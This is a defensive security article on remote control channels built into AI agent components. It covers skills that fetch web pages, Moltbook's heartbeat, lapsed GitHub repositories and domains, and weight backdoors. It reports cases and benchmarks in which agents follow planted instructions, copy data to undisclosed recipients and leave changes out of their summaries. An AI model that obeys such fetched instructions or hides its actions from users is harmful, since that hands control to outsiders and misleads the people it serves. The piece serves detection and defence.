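# Pre-embedded remote control channels in AI agent software: how they arise and how to detect them

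## What is a pre-embedded remote control channel?

A pre-embedded remote control channel is a way for an outsider to change what an AI agent does, built into a shared component before the user installs it. The outsider may be the component's author, the owner of a web page that the component reads, or an attacker who has taken over either one's account. The channel can be plainly visible, and its author may have meant no harm. A single instruction to read a web page before each task is enough, because the page's owner can change the page later and the agent will read the new version.

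### The parts of an agent

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and use online services for a user. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, finds tool requests in its output, runs them, and holds the permissions that limit them. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, describe the model's output as a control signal. They argue that an attacker who cannot alter an ordinary application's code mostly has to find a bug in how it handles input, whereas any text that reaches an agent's context window (all the input the model has at that moment) may influence the next command. OpenClaw, the agent they studied, is open-source software that runs on the user's own machine and takes messages from chat services.

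Users extend a harness with parts that other people wrote, such as skills. A skill is a shareable folder of instructions for one kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, requires only a file named SKILL.md with a name, a description and the instructions. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains that a skill loads in stages. At startup, the model sees the name and description of every installed skill, roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a request matches a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md, and it opens further files only if the instructions refer to them. The agent runs scripts and receives their output without loading the code into the context window, so it can run a script that the model has never read.

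Users install skills from registries, public catalogues such as ClawHub, SkillsMP and skills.sh. For *Inside the Skill Market*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026) searched four registries for software-engineering skills. By June 2026 they had collected 775,790 results, and 25,139 skills remained after they removed duplicates.

A plugin is an installable bundle of components. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, these can include skills, hooks, MCP servers and definitions of helper agents. Users mostly get plugins and their updates through a marketplace, which in Anthropic's usage is just a list of plugins and where to fetch them. An enabled plugin is active in every session, even if the user never invokes it, and anything it runs has the user's privileges.

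An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside systems. The server may run on the user's machine or on someone else's. The Model Context Protocol specification classes tools as arbitrary code execution and descriptions of what they do as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles.

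A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call. The model decides whether a skill is relevant, but it doesn't decide whether a hook runs. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) therefore recommends hooks for any requirement that must hold every time.

Instruction files are local text files that the harness loads as standing instructions for the agent. At the start of each session, OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* copies several of them into the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, HEARTBEAT.md holds instructions for the agent's periodic wake-ups, and MEMORY.md holds notes that carry over from one session to the next. Any program that can write to these files can give the agent instructions.

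Ordinary code packages, the libraries that programmers install from registries such as npm, can also do so. A package may bring in others that the user never chose (transitive dependencies). Install scripts run automatically with the user's permissions, as ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses) wrote a malicious Go library. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked on a project that used the library, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file's instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this added little to the risk of a compromised package, which can already run code. That is true, but the test also showed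 that an agent can take instructions from a component unrelated to agents.

### Command and control

Long before AI agents, security teams used the term "command-and-control channel" for a path by which a remote party sends orders to software on other people's machines, often with results sent back. Usually, an attacker first gets malicious software onto the machine. The software then contacts a server at intervals, collects orders, carries them out and reports the results.

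MITRE, the American non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, records that attackers commonly disguise this exchange as normal traffic. Some post their commands on a popular website, where one more connection attracts no notice. The catalogue also lists one-way channels, in which commands come in and nothing goes back, so a defender who watches only for outgoing stolen data will miss them.

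ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a technique called *AI Agent* (AML.T0108), in which the attacker uses an agent already on the victim's machine for command and control. Agents often have tools that run shell commands, reach the internet and work with other services, so the attacker doesn't need conventional malware. The attacker changes the agent's behaviour through prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the model reads), then uses the agent's tools to fetch and execute further orders. To keep control, the attacker alters the agent's configuration or poisons its context, and may also instruct the agent not to report these actions to the user.

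*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives two preconditions for remote control. The attacker's instructions must persist from one session to the next, and the application must fetch untrusted data from the internet. When both are met, the attacker can redirect the agent at every run instead of settling its behaviour once, at the moment of injection. An attacker who starts from prompt injection has to bring both about, but a shared component can meet them from the outset, because it stays installed between sessions and may fetch data as part of its normal work.

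### A three-part test

A path in an agent's software is a remote control channel if three things are true of it:

1. Someone other than the user can change the content after review.
2. The agent follows that content as instructions, or runs it as code.
3. No independent check stands between the change and the agent's action.

"Pre-embedded" adds that the path came with the component, so that the user installed it along with everything else.

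Content usually becomes changeable through a mutable reference, such as a web address or a package version given as "latest". The content behind such a reference can change after someone has reviewed the component. Pinning prevents this by fixing a dependency to one exact version, ideally with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that stops matching if anyone alters a single character.

It is harder to determine whether an agent "follows" a piece of text than whether it runs a script. Language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, which Brodt and colleagues treat as the root cause of prompt injection. A skill may read a page only for an exchange rate, but the agent may still obey a sentence that someone has added to the page. So when the content is prose, an auditor has to treat this condition as a matter of degree.

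A check is independent when neither the party who can change the content nor the agent that reads it decides the outcome. Examples include comparing the content with a stored hash and having a person review the new version before the agent reads it. An encrypted connection is not an independent check, because it proves only that the content came from the right server, and someone else may control that server by now.

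The three conditions do not depend on intent. A vendor's automatic updates meet them if nobody except the vendor looks at the new version. The "heartbeat" of Moltbook, a social network for agents, also met them, because it had agents fetch instructions from its site at intervals. The test will therefore cover a good deal of software that has never hurt anyone. A narrower test would have to depend on the intent of whoever owns the page or account, which an auditor cannot determine from the files and which can change when the owner does. How much harm one such channel could do across many machines is a separate question that depends partly on how many agents read the same address.

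### Five cases

| Case | Can an outsider change the content after review? | Does the agent follow or run it? | Is it a pre-embedded channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off prompt injection | No | Yes | No |
| One-time malware download | Only until the download | Yes | No, once the file has arrived |
| Script that only sends data out | No | Nothing comes in | No |
| Backdoor in model weights | No | Yes | No |
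| Skill that reads a web page on every run | Yes | Yes, if it takes guidance from the page | Yes, unless a check intervenes |

In a one-off prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email or a web page, and the agent follows them while doing another task. Each injection delivers one message, so the attacker has to inject again to send another. The attack doesn't use a path introduced by an installed component.

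Injected text can, however, leave lasting instructions. In October 2024, the ZombAI demonstration stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep fetching new commands from GitHub, the code-hosting site. Brodt and colleagues call it the earliest command-and-control capability built from prompts alone. The channel meets all three conditions but is not pre-embedded, because the instruction came from a web page that ChatGPT browsed. Brodt and colleagues reviewed thirty-six incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and identified command and control in only two.

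A one-time download is a borderline case. Suwansathit and colleagues report a malicious OpenClaw skill that ran a two-stage dropper, a small program that fetches and starts another. The file's host can replace it until the agent fetches it, so the path stays open between the review and the first run. After that, the host can edit the file without affecting that machine. The machine then has a serious but ordinary infection, and if the new program starts contacting a server for commands, it has opened a separate, conventional command-and-control channel. OpenClaw does filter the commands its agent runs, but that filter doesn't count as a check here because the dropper worked inside the model's context and bypassed it.

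Data theft sends data out rather than bringing instructions in. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step has the agent upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. This attack needs no script and may do great damage. But the thief gains no control over the agent, because the instruction never changes and the outside address sends back nothing for the agent to obey.

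Auditors should confirm that a reporting path like this is one-way. Claude Code's HTTP hooks post a description of each event to a web address, but according to Anthropic's reference, the harness also reads the reply, which can carry a decision such as refusing a tool call. Whoever runs that address therefore has some influence over the agent.

A backdoor in model weights, the stored numbers that determine a model's behaviour, is a hidden response to a trigger. An attacker can add one through training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses poisoned datasets and model files that lead coding agents to run hostile code. An attacker can also edit the weights directly. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique Microsoft's researchers demonstrated by changing fewer than ten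 rarely active neurons. The altered model behaved normally until the trigger appeared, then produced the attacker's command. Microsoft has not seen the method in real attacks.

Such a model fails the test because its commands are fixed in the weights. An attacker who can get the trigger into the model's input can choose when to set off a command, but can't send a new one. Auditing is also different, because reliable detection depends on comparing the weights with the unmodified original.

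The two problems can still occur together. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes an example in which the agent downloads and runs code from the attacker's server when 2027 begins. The weights have not changed, but the attacker can replace the code on the server until then, so the download needs separate testing.

A skill that reads a web page on every run is a clear example of a pre-embedded remote control channel. Anthropic warns that skills that fetch from external URLs are particularly risky, and that even a trustworthy skill can become unsafe when something it depends on changes. Yet PromptArmor, a security company, reports in *50 percent of skills include external packages and urls* that 52.1% of 1,046,413 skills use an external package or URL. Only some of these skills will follow instructions in what they fetch.

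The nearest commercial equivalent to the three-part test is a warning from Snyk, another security company, whose scanner audits skills on the skills.sh registry. The warning, W012, is labeled "runtime URL that controls agent". One audit on skills.sh lists it separately from exposure to third-party content, which covers prompt injection from any page the agent visits. Another, for skills.sh's *1k-new-skill* (2026), applies W012 to a skill that, when it runs, must fetch two web pages of Anthropic's documentation on how to write skills and extract guidelines from them.

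## How does text from a remote party become an agent's action?

Remote text becomes an action in six steps. The harness loads a component, the component triggers a fetch, the fetched text enters the model's context window, the model treats it as part of the task, the harness carries out the action specified in the model's output, and sometimes a result goes back to the remote party.

A skill called money-radar shows how the steps work together. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported it as one of five harmful skills that ClawHub's scanners had failed to block between February and May 2026. Its publisher presented it as a financial adviser that compared brokerages, banks, crypto exchanges and money-transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. But it steered users to affiliate links, which pay a commission to whoever supplied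 them. OpenClaw deleted the skill after Unit 42 reported it.

### Loading and fetching

According to Suwansathit and colleagues, OpenClaw treats a loaded skill's instructions as trusted, with the same authority as the operator's. The user grants that trust once, when installing the skill, and nobody has to approve it again.

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, compared disk images of an OpenClaw machine before and after each of a series of actions to find out what evidence the actions left. The session index can contain a snapshot of the available skills, with the path to each SKILL.md, its source and the prompt text that OpenClaw generated from the skills. The snapshot shows which skills were available, but to establish that the agent used one, an auditor needs the session transcript, where OpenClaw records messages, tool calls and results.

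Money-radar's SKILL.md required the agent to start every use by downloading referrals.json from the publisher's site. The download took a few lines of ordinary code, and the site's domain was already known from campaigns that trick people into pasting hostile commands. *Authoring Agent Skills* recommends checking each external address against the skill's stated purpose. Money-radar could have passed that check, because a financial advice skill has an obvious reason to look up current products.

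The same skill files can contain a working channel in one product but not in another, because a fetch depends on the network access the skill has where it runs. Skills that run through Anthropic's API have no network access, whereas skills in Claude Code have the same access as any other program on the user's computer.

OpenClaw's transcript stores the arguments of every tool call. If the agent makes a network request itself, those arguments include the address. If a bundled script makes the request, the transcript may show only that the script ran, so the auditor also needs a network log. According to NVIDIA, the log in OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, records the destination, the port, the program that made the connection, and whether the sandbox allowed it. Such an entry identifies the server but does not include the content of its reply.

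### From the page to the model's decision

The harness adds the output of a tool call to the model's context. For money-radar, the output was a list of about 60 products in eight categories, each with a tracked referral link. OpenClaw also saves the output in the transcript. If the publisher has since changed the file, the transcript may hold the only surviving copy of what the agent read.

OpenClaw does not save the complete context window, however. Gruber and Hilgert warn that memory and configuration files may have changed before an investigation, and that in long sessions the harness replaces earlier conversation with a summary. According to OpenClaw's *Logging*, the default diagnostics record the size and duration of each model call but not the prompt or the response. A debugging option saves a shortened copy with secrets removed, but only if someone has already switched it on.

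The model then has to act on what it has read. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge the source of text more by how it sounds than by its label, so a model can mistake a fetched page for a request from the user.

Money-radar worked without any such confusion. Its SKILL.md contained a fixed instruction always to use the supplied links, so data alone in the fetched file was enough to direct the agent. The publisher could edit that file to change the recommended products or favour those with higher commissions, and an auditor searching it for commands would have found none. The path still meets the second condition of the three-part test, because the instruction requires the agent to act on whatever the file contains.

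The model's decision leaves the weakest evidence of any step. A log may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email. As *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, this sequence doesn't establish whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. OpenClaw saves any reasoning text the model's provider returns, but Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries, and that models often don't mention the cues that shaped their answers.

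*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconstruct the missing link between remote text and an agent's action. The software goes back from a suspicious tool call to the user request that preceded it. It then works out which fetched material informed each call after that request, and marks the calls whose action, target or limits don't fit the request. It follows the marked calls backwards to find where the malicious text came in. In tests on logs of successful attacks, mixed with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls, it found the entry point 94.17% of the time.

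The method needs records of the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. Someone must also notice a suspicious tool call first. The method would probably have been of little use against money-radar, where the harm was a recommendation in an otherwise normal answer.

### From the decision to the machine, and back

When OpenClaw runs a model's command outside the sandbox, the command has full access to files and processes on the user's machine. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the software has no way to tell a call that an attacker caused from one that the operator wanted. OpenClaw can hold high-risk calls until a person approves them, but the money-radar skill presented its links as advice, which is what the user had installed it to give.

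For shell commands, the transcript may include the duration and the exit code, which indicates whether the command succeeded. A separate runtime log records when each tool call starts and ends. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript.

OpenClaw deletes these runtime logs after 24 hours. In the version that Gruber and Hilgert examined, the cleanup ran when the program started, so an investigator should copy the logs before restarting anything. Transcripts last longer, because when a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames its transcript and leaves it on the disk. They can also contain much that the user never saw, because with some models OpenClaw displays only the final answer, not the tool calls.

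A channel can work without the last step, in which the agent reports back. Unit 42 doesn't describe agents that used the money-radar skill reporting anything to its publisher, who could have learned of a sale from the commission. Each download from the server would still have revealed that a copy of the skill was in use.

When an agent does send results, the evidence is an outgoing tool call or network connection. Unit 42 advises comparing every external connection with the skill's documentation and treating discrepancies as signs of risk. This comparison reveals undisclosed addresses, but Money-radar's address was in its SKILL.md, so an auditor would also have had to ask who controlled the site and what the agent did with the reply.

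### Polling code and written instructions

A remote control channel can be code that repeatedly checks a server for new orders, or a written instruction for the agent to read a page.

| | Code that polls a server | Instruction to read a page |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the component | An address and code that acts on the reply | A sentence containing an address |
| What carries out the orders | The script | The agent, with its usual tools |
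| Evidence in the transcript | Often only the script's start and its output | The address and the text the agent read |
| Evidence in the network log | A script contacting a server, often at regular intervals | The agent's usual program visiting a website |

The written form may contain no malicious code, because the agent already has the tools that could later do damage. A sentence such as "check the current guidelines before you start" is the same whether the guidelines are legitimate or malicious. Conventional scanners look for known malicious files, addresses and patterns of code, and a component like this may contain none of them.

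A request that fetches a remote party's text is hard to distinguish from an agent's other traffic. An agent doing research may visit dozens of sites, and this request comes from the same program over the same kind of encrypted connection. One audit on skills.sh applies Snyk's W012 warning to a skill whose research agents read other people's SKILL.md files from GitHub and put the content into their prompts. Connections to GitHub are normal on a programmer's machine. The audit rates these addresses as high risk, but it doesn't show that anyone has misused them.

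Regular timing is a better clue to polling code, although plenty of harmless software also checks for updates on a schedule. Many components combine code with written instructions. Money-radar, for example, used code to fetch its list and a written instruction to make the agent follow it.

For an attacker, an instruction on a web page is less reliable than a script because it works only if the model follows it. A script executes its commands every time, and the model may never see the code, which leaves it no chance to refuse.

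### How often do agents comply?

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents carry out harmful steps in an installed skill's workflow. Its benchmark has 91 malicious tasks and 50 benign ones. In each task, the user asks for something ordinary, such as a transcription or a status email, and the agent has a relevant skill installed. In the malicious tasks, that skill also contains a harmful step, such as copying the email to an undisclosed recipient.

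Ten of the malicious tasks use skills found on ClawHub. For the other 81, the researchers added a harmful step to a popular benign skill. Everything ran in a sandbox with fake credentials and harmless destinations. The researchers decided in advance what evidence would show a successful attack. They counted a block only if the agent reached the harmful step and then refused it, warned about it or made it safe.

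They ran each model with a minimal set of tools, and most of them also inside a full harness such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. These are some of the results, out of 91 malicious tasks:

| Model | Minimal tools: carried out | Minimal tools: blocked | Full harness: carried out | Full harness: blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 30 | 33 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | 27 | 1 | 72 | 3 |
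| GPT-5.4-mini | 43 | 0 | 64 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 | 0 | 54 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | 5 | Not tested | Not tested |

In the remaining runs, the agent never reached the harmful step, left no evidence of carrying it out, or produced an inconclusive result. Sonnet both carried out and blocked more attacks in Claude Code because it reached the harmful step more often. It refused none of the 50 benign tasks there, so it was not simply refusing everything. We can conclude little from Haiku's low figure with minimal tools, because 56 of those runs were inconclusive. The researchers also tested models in OpenClaw, but the combination was too unstable for them to draw conclusions about its defences.

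In AgentTrap, agents were most likely to comply when the harmful step looked like routine setup, such as changing a configuration file or connecting a service. They were less likely to follow instructions hidden in documents and other material they read during the task. Most of AgentTrap's harmful steps came with the skill, whereas a remote channel can deliver them later in a fetched page. A model may be less likely to follow instructions in the page, but the skill may have told it to do what the page says. AgentTrap doesn't separately measure cases where a skill tells the agent to follow a fetched page, so its rates don't estimate how often a remote order would succeed.

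Zhuang and colleagues also uploaded the 91 malicious packages to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, and it flagged none of them. Their explanation is that the harm lies in the meaning of the instructions, which signature matching doesn't capture. The safe destinations in the test packages may also have contributed, because the engines had no known malicious address to match.

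Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, found even higher rates in a narrower test. They used six language models to wrap 471 real shell commands in harmless-looking skills, typically as a required preparation step. Over 5,629 runs, Google's Gemini CLI tried to execute the command about 96% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen Code 72–74%. The agents explicitly recognised a safety problem in 1.99% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the command or mentioned it without running it, so a failed attack is weak evidence that an agent can defend itself.

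Both studies used models available by mid-2026, and newer ones may do better or worse.

### Control through prompts

In March 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that an outsider could keep control of OpenClaw and two similar agents through prompts alone. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, his account of the work, describes agents that checked in for new objectives written in ordinary language and worked out how to achieve them. Because he gained control through prompt injection rather than a pre-embedded channel, the demonstration is evidence about what happens once a channel is in place.

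Some agents followed only part of their orders, and one eventually ignored them. Another found the added instructions while summarising its daily notes.

Rehberger recommends running OpenClaw on a dedicated, isolated machine, patching it daily and keeping most personal information away from it. He advises against saving money by using a cheaper model for the agent's periodic wake-ups, because weaker models are easier to manipulate, and suggests making the wake-ups less frequent instead. Organisations should know which agents they have and where, and be able to shut them down immediately and replace their credentials.

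For detection, he recommends logging prompts and reasoning, because without them it is very hard to establish why an agent acted as it did. He also suggests monitoring skills and configuration files for unexpected changes. This can reveal an attacker's edits to an instruction file, but not changes to a web page that a skill reads.

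## How do such channels arise without hostile intent?

The owner of a web page that a skill reads usually has an ordinary reason to change it, such as wanting every installed copy of the skill to follow the latest instructions without users having to reinstall it. Channels also arise through neglect, when someone lets a domain expire or renames an account and a stranger takes over the old address. Software vendors often keep the ability to change their products after installation, mainly to fix security flaws quickly.

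### A convenience feature: Moltbook's heartbeat

Moltbook, the social network for agents, spread through a skill. Willison (2026) described the process in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* at the end of January, when the site's home page showed 32,912 agents. A user sent their OpenClaw agent a link to a file on Moltbook's site. The agent followed the file's installation instructions and saved four files from the site in its skills folder. It could then register an account, read posts and write its own.

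The instructions also had the agent add an entry to its own HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default (Ge, 2026, *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*), and the agent then works through the file's contents. Moltbook's entry had the agent check when it last visited the site. If four hours or more had passed, the agent was to fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook, follow it and record the time.

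One of the four files saved at installation was a copy of the same heartbeat.md. A reviewer would have learned little from reading it, because the entry sent the agent to the version on the site.

The instruction was in plain English in a public file, though a user who only forwarded a link may never have opened it. A new site would want such an instruction because its owner could add a feature and have every agent using it the same day. Willison warned that users had better hope the owner never betrayed them and nobody broke into the site. With OpenClaw's default settings, a single edit to heartbeat.md would have reached every running agent within about four and a half hours.

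The posts on Moltbook opened another path. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the AI security company Irregular, calls the feed an "unauthenticated control plane". A control plane is the part of a system that carries orders rather than ordinary data, and on Moltbook nobody verified who was giving them. Only the site's owner could edit heartbeat.md, but anyone who could post had a chance to influence the agents that read the feed.

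The channel's influence depends on how often agents obey what they read. Irregular argues from the design and doesn't measure this. In its most worrying scenario, an agent copies an instruction from a post into HEARTBEAT.md, a file the agent can edit. From then on, the harness loads the instruction as if the user had written it, so the attacker never has to post again. Entries in that file are also short, which leaves little room for context or warnings that might make the agent hesitate.

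Irregular compares the connected agents to an "opt-in botnet". A botnet is a group of machines that one attacker controls together, normally after infecting each of them. Moltbook's users had connected their agents voluntarily, given them wide permissions and left them running unattended. Irregular says someone could use such a group to knock websites offline or relay traffic to hide its origin, for example, but doesn't report that anyone did.

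404 Media reported that a misconfigured database let anyone take control of the agents' accounts on Moltbook and post whatever they wanted. Controlling an account is much less than controlling the agent on its user's machine or heartbeat.md, but it let an intruder put text in front of other agents under an established account's name. Even users who had chosen a trustworthy model and harness therefore depended on how Moltbook's database was configured.

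### Renamed accounts and lapsed domains

If the holder of a linked address gives it up and someone else takes it, the link still works but leads to the new holder's content. This can happen when a domain registration lapses, or when an author changes their username on GitHub, which hosts most skills.

After such a change, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one. Everything that used the old address keeps working, so nobody has a reason to correct it. But anyone can register the old username. If the new holder creates a repository (a project's storage space on GitHub) with the same name as the old one, the redirect stops and requests go to the new repository. GitHub prevents this for popular projects by retiring the names of repositories that have passed a certain number of downloads, but less popular ones remain exposed.

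In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) checked 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub for this weakness. They registered the abandoned usernames, then entered the old repository names on GitHub to see whether it would allow them. They did not create the repositories, so the redirects stayed intact. They found seven repositories that an outsider could have taken over, and 121 skills that pointed to them. Skills.sh listed 77 of the skills and SkillsDirectory the other 44. The researchers have kept the usernames so that nobody else can use them.

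That is about one skill in 2,000, but the true number is probably higher because the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars (users' marks of approval), as GitHub accounts have to be registered by hand. Most of the exposed skills had few users. Of those on Skills.sh, the median had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032. Harmless broken references were far more common. By the time the researchers tried to collect them, 21,800 skills listed in the marketplaces' indexes had disappeared from their repositories.

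The risk depends on how a marketplace delivers its skills. ClawHub sends users its own stored copies. Skills.sh keeps only an index, and its installer downloads each skill from GitHub. SkillsDirectory offered downloads from its website, but its command-line tool also downloaded them from GitHub. Holzbauer and colleagues reported the problem to the affected platforms and advised them to distribute the skills directly. A stored copy would ensure that users receive the same files the marketplace scanned.

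It would not help with links inside the skill. Someone who took over one of the seven repositories would reach people who installed or reinstalled the skill afterwards, but existing copies would not change until they were downloaded again. If a skill has its agent read a page every time it is used, the new owner of that page's address can also reach copies installed long ago.

The security company AIR studied dead links of this sort and called the attack SkillJacking. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, 925 skills were taking dependencies and prompts from dead links. AIR registered the links and, in Sequoia's words, "took control of the roughly 134,000 agents" that had installed the skills. Every public scanner AIR tested missed the problem.

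Sequoia is an investor in AIR, which announced in September that it sells a firewall for AI agents (AIR, 2026), so both companies benefit from a large number. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* recommends scepticism about the figures in another AIR study for the same reason. The 134,000 also seems to be a count of installations. AIR could have controlled an agent through a dead link only if the agent was still in use, ran the skill, fetched the link and acted on the reply. The number of agents that contacted AIR's servers would be a better measure, but Sequoia doesn't give it. The count of 925 skills is more useful than the 134,000 because anyone can check whether a link is dead.

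A study of llms.txt files, in which websites describe their contents for AI systems, provides more direct evidence that agents act on references nobody owns. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. On 120 of the sites, they found a file that pointed to an unregistered code package or domain. They registered a handful of these names and published packages that did nothing except contact the researchers' server.

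TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that the first machine, which belonged to a Fortune 500 company, made contact within an hour, and that a few dozen more followed. TechRadar lists mundane possible causes, including renamed or abandoned packages, copying errors, and documentation in which a language model invented a package name.

An llms.txt file is not part of an installed component, so these were not pre-embedded channels. But a skill can easily create such a channel by having its agent read a website's documentation before each task. The skill's author may have checked every link in the skill and still not know what the documentation links to.

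An auditor also has to check whether the name of each package a skill depends on still belongs to its original owner. According to *skills registry threat models* (2026), a skill can declare dependencies from npm, pip, cargo and several other package managers at once. Installing the skill runs install commands across all of them, from a list the user never read.

The Hacker News' *Domain Security* reports that attackers spent nearly $7 million on expired domains, a practice that the security company Infoblox tracks. They wanted the domains' existing traffic and reputation so they could send people to scams and malware. A domain that agents read for instructions would be attractive for much the same reason, since the agents are already set up to follow it.

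### Vendor updates and remote settings

A vendor that updates a coding agent automatically can change how every copy behaves. These updates can meet the three-part test even though most users want them and the vendor has not taken over anyone's address.

Plugins give more people such a channel. If a marketplace delivers updates as well as first installations, the plugin's author and whoever maintains the marketplace's list can each change what the agent does after the plugin is installed.

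Remotely managed settings work similarly. An organisation's administrator changes a rule in one place, and each copy of the harness fetches it. Such settings can be nearly as dangerous as code. If they can add a hook, whoever controls them can run code on every machine. Settings that add an MCP server or remove an approval prompt also give that person considerable control. An auditor should find out which settings an administrator can change remotely, and which of those changes a user has to approve.

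The best argument for automatic updates is speed. Before it launched its product, AIR built a system called MOAK that writes working attacks on newly published vulnerabilities without human help. In one demonstration, by Sequoia's account, it exploited a flaw in React, a widely used web library, in 21 minutes, whereas a typical company needs about six days to install a patch. One demonstration by a company with a commercial interest doesn't establish how fast attackers usually are. Still, a user who reads each update before installing it remains exposed in the meantime, and agents do have serious flaws. Holzbauer and colleagues mention a since-fixed flaw called ClawJacked that let an attacker take control of OpenClaw.

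Central administration has a similar advantage. When an organisation learns that a skill is malicious, someone has to remove it from every affected machine. AIR sells a tool that can revoke a skill across thousands of agents at once. That tool is itself a remote control channel, but a company that found a hijacked skill on many of its laptops would want it.

The argument against such channels is that an attacker who takes one over can reach every machine its operator can. Irregular makes this argument about Moltbook, where the maintainer, or anyone who had taken over the maintainer's ability to publish, could push a change to all connected agents. The same applies to a vendor. An attacker needs only one account with the right to publish, instead of having to break into thousands of machines. The malicious update would come from the vendor's usual server, so nothing obvious would cause the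 user's machine to reject it.

The case for automatic updates varies by component, and is much stronger for a harness than for a skill that formats spreadsheets. The harness constantly takes in messages and web pages from strangers, so delaying a fix can be dangerous, and its vendor may well employ people to protect the release process. The skill seldom needs a fix within the hour, and its security may depend on one person's password.

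Users of a hosted MCP server can't accept or decline updates, because the program runs on the publisher's machine. Ox Security, which sells software security products, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, so nobody else could verify what code was in use. The percentage seems to describe only the servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious, and may not hold for MCP servers in general. But with any hosted server, even if the publisher posts the source code, users can't confirm that the server runs that code or will keep running it.

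### What makes such a channel acceptable?

Whether a channel is worth its risk depends mainly on how openly its author discloses it, whether the user's software can authenticate the content it delivers, how much that content can make the agent do, and whether the user can refuse a change.

Useful disclosure covers the address, who controls it, how often the agent reads it, and what the agent does with the reply. Anyone who opened Moltbook's skill file could find most of this information. But the same was true of money-radar's skill file, so disclosure alone is not enough.

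Authentication means proving who approved the content. Irregular recommends cryptographic signatures for skills, plugins and other integrations, which show that the holder of a private key approved exactly these files. Signatures work well against lapsed addresses, because a stranger who registers an expired domain doesn't get the previous owner's key, so the user's software can reject whatever the stranger publishes. They work less well if an attacker breaks into the vendor's systems, since the attacker may be able to sign the malicious version too. They would help very little with a feed like Moltbook's, where the posts come from strangers and, as Irregular points out, text can lead an agent to do harm even when all its tools are genuine.

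Narrow scope limits the damage when the other safeguards fail. Irregular gives the example of a weather skill that declares access to one weather service and no permission to write local files. If something the agent reads prompts it to exceed those permissions, the platform blocks the action and records the attempt. Ge examined OpenClaw's code as of March 2026 and found that skills declared their own permissions, that nothing independent compared those declarations with what the skills did, and that the sandbox was off unless the user enabled it. An instruction in Moltbook's heartbeat.md could therefore use nearly all of the agent's capabilities.

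An author can also narrow a channel by fetching less. If a script reads an exchange rate from a web page and accepts only a number, the page's owner can supply a wrong rate and nothing else.

Ge tested another kind of limit, in which a separate model judges whether each risky tool call fits the user's original task. On a benchmark of 1,081 tool calls, five such judges stopped 93.0–98.5% of the malicious calls that came from injected instructions or poisoned documents. The judges that struck a reasonable balance between catching attacks and allowing harmless calls stopped 75–94% of the calls that came from malicious skills. The simulated attackers knew nothing about the judge and didn't adapt to it. A heartbeat would probably also make judging harder, because the user has asked for nothing at that moment and the standing task is to follow the page's instructions, so almost any instruction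 there will appear to fit.

The ability to refuse changes matters most when someone new takes control of a channel. A user should be able to stay on a version that someone has reviewed, or turn off the remote part and keep the rest. Moltbook's users could delete the entry from HEARTBEAT.md and lose the regular visits, but the design did not let them see a new heartbeat.md before their agents followed it. An organisation can pin the current version of a vendor's software, try the next one on a few machines and let urgent security fixes through sooner. A user of a hosted MCP server can only disconnect, and would first have to notice that something had changed.

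## How do attackers plant such channels deliberately?

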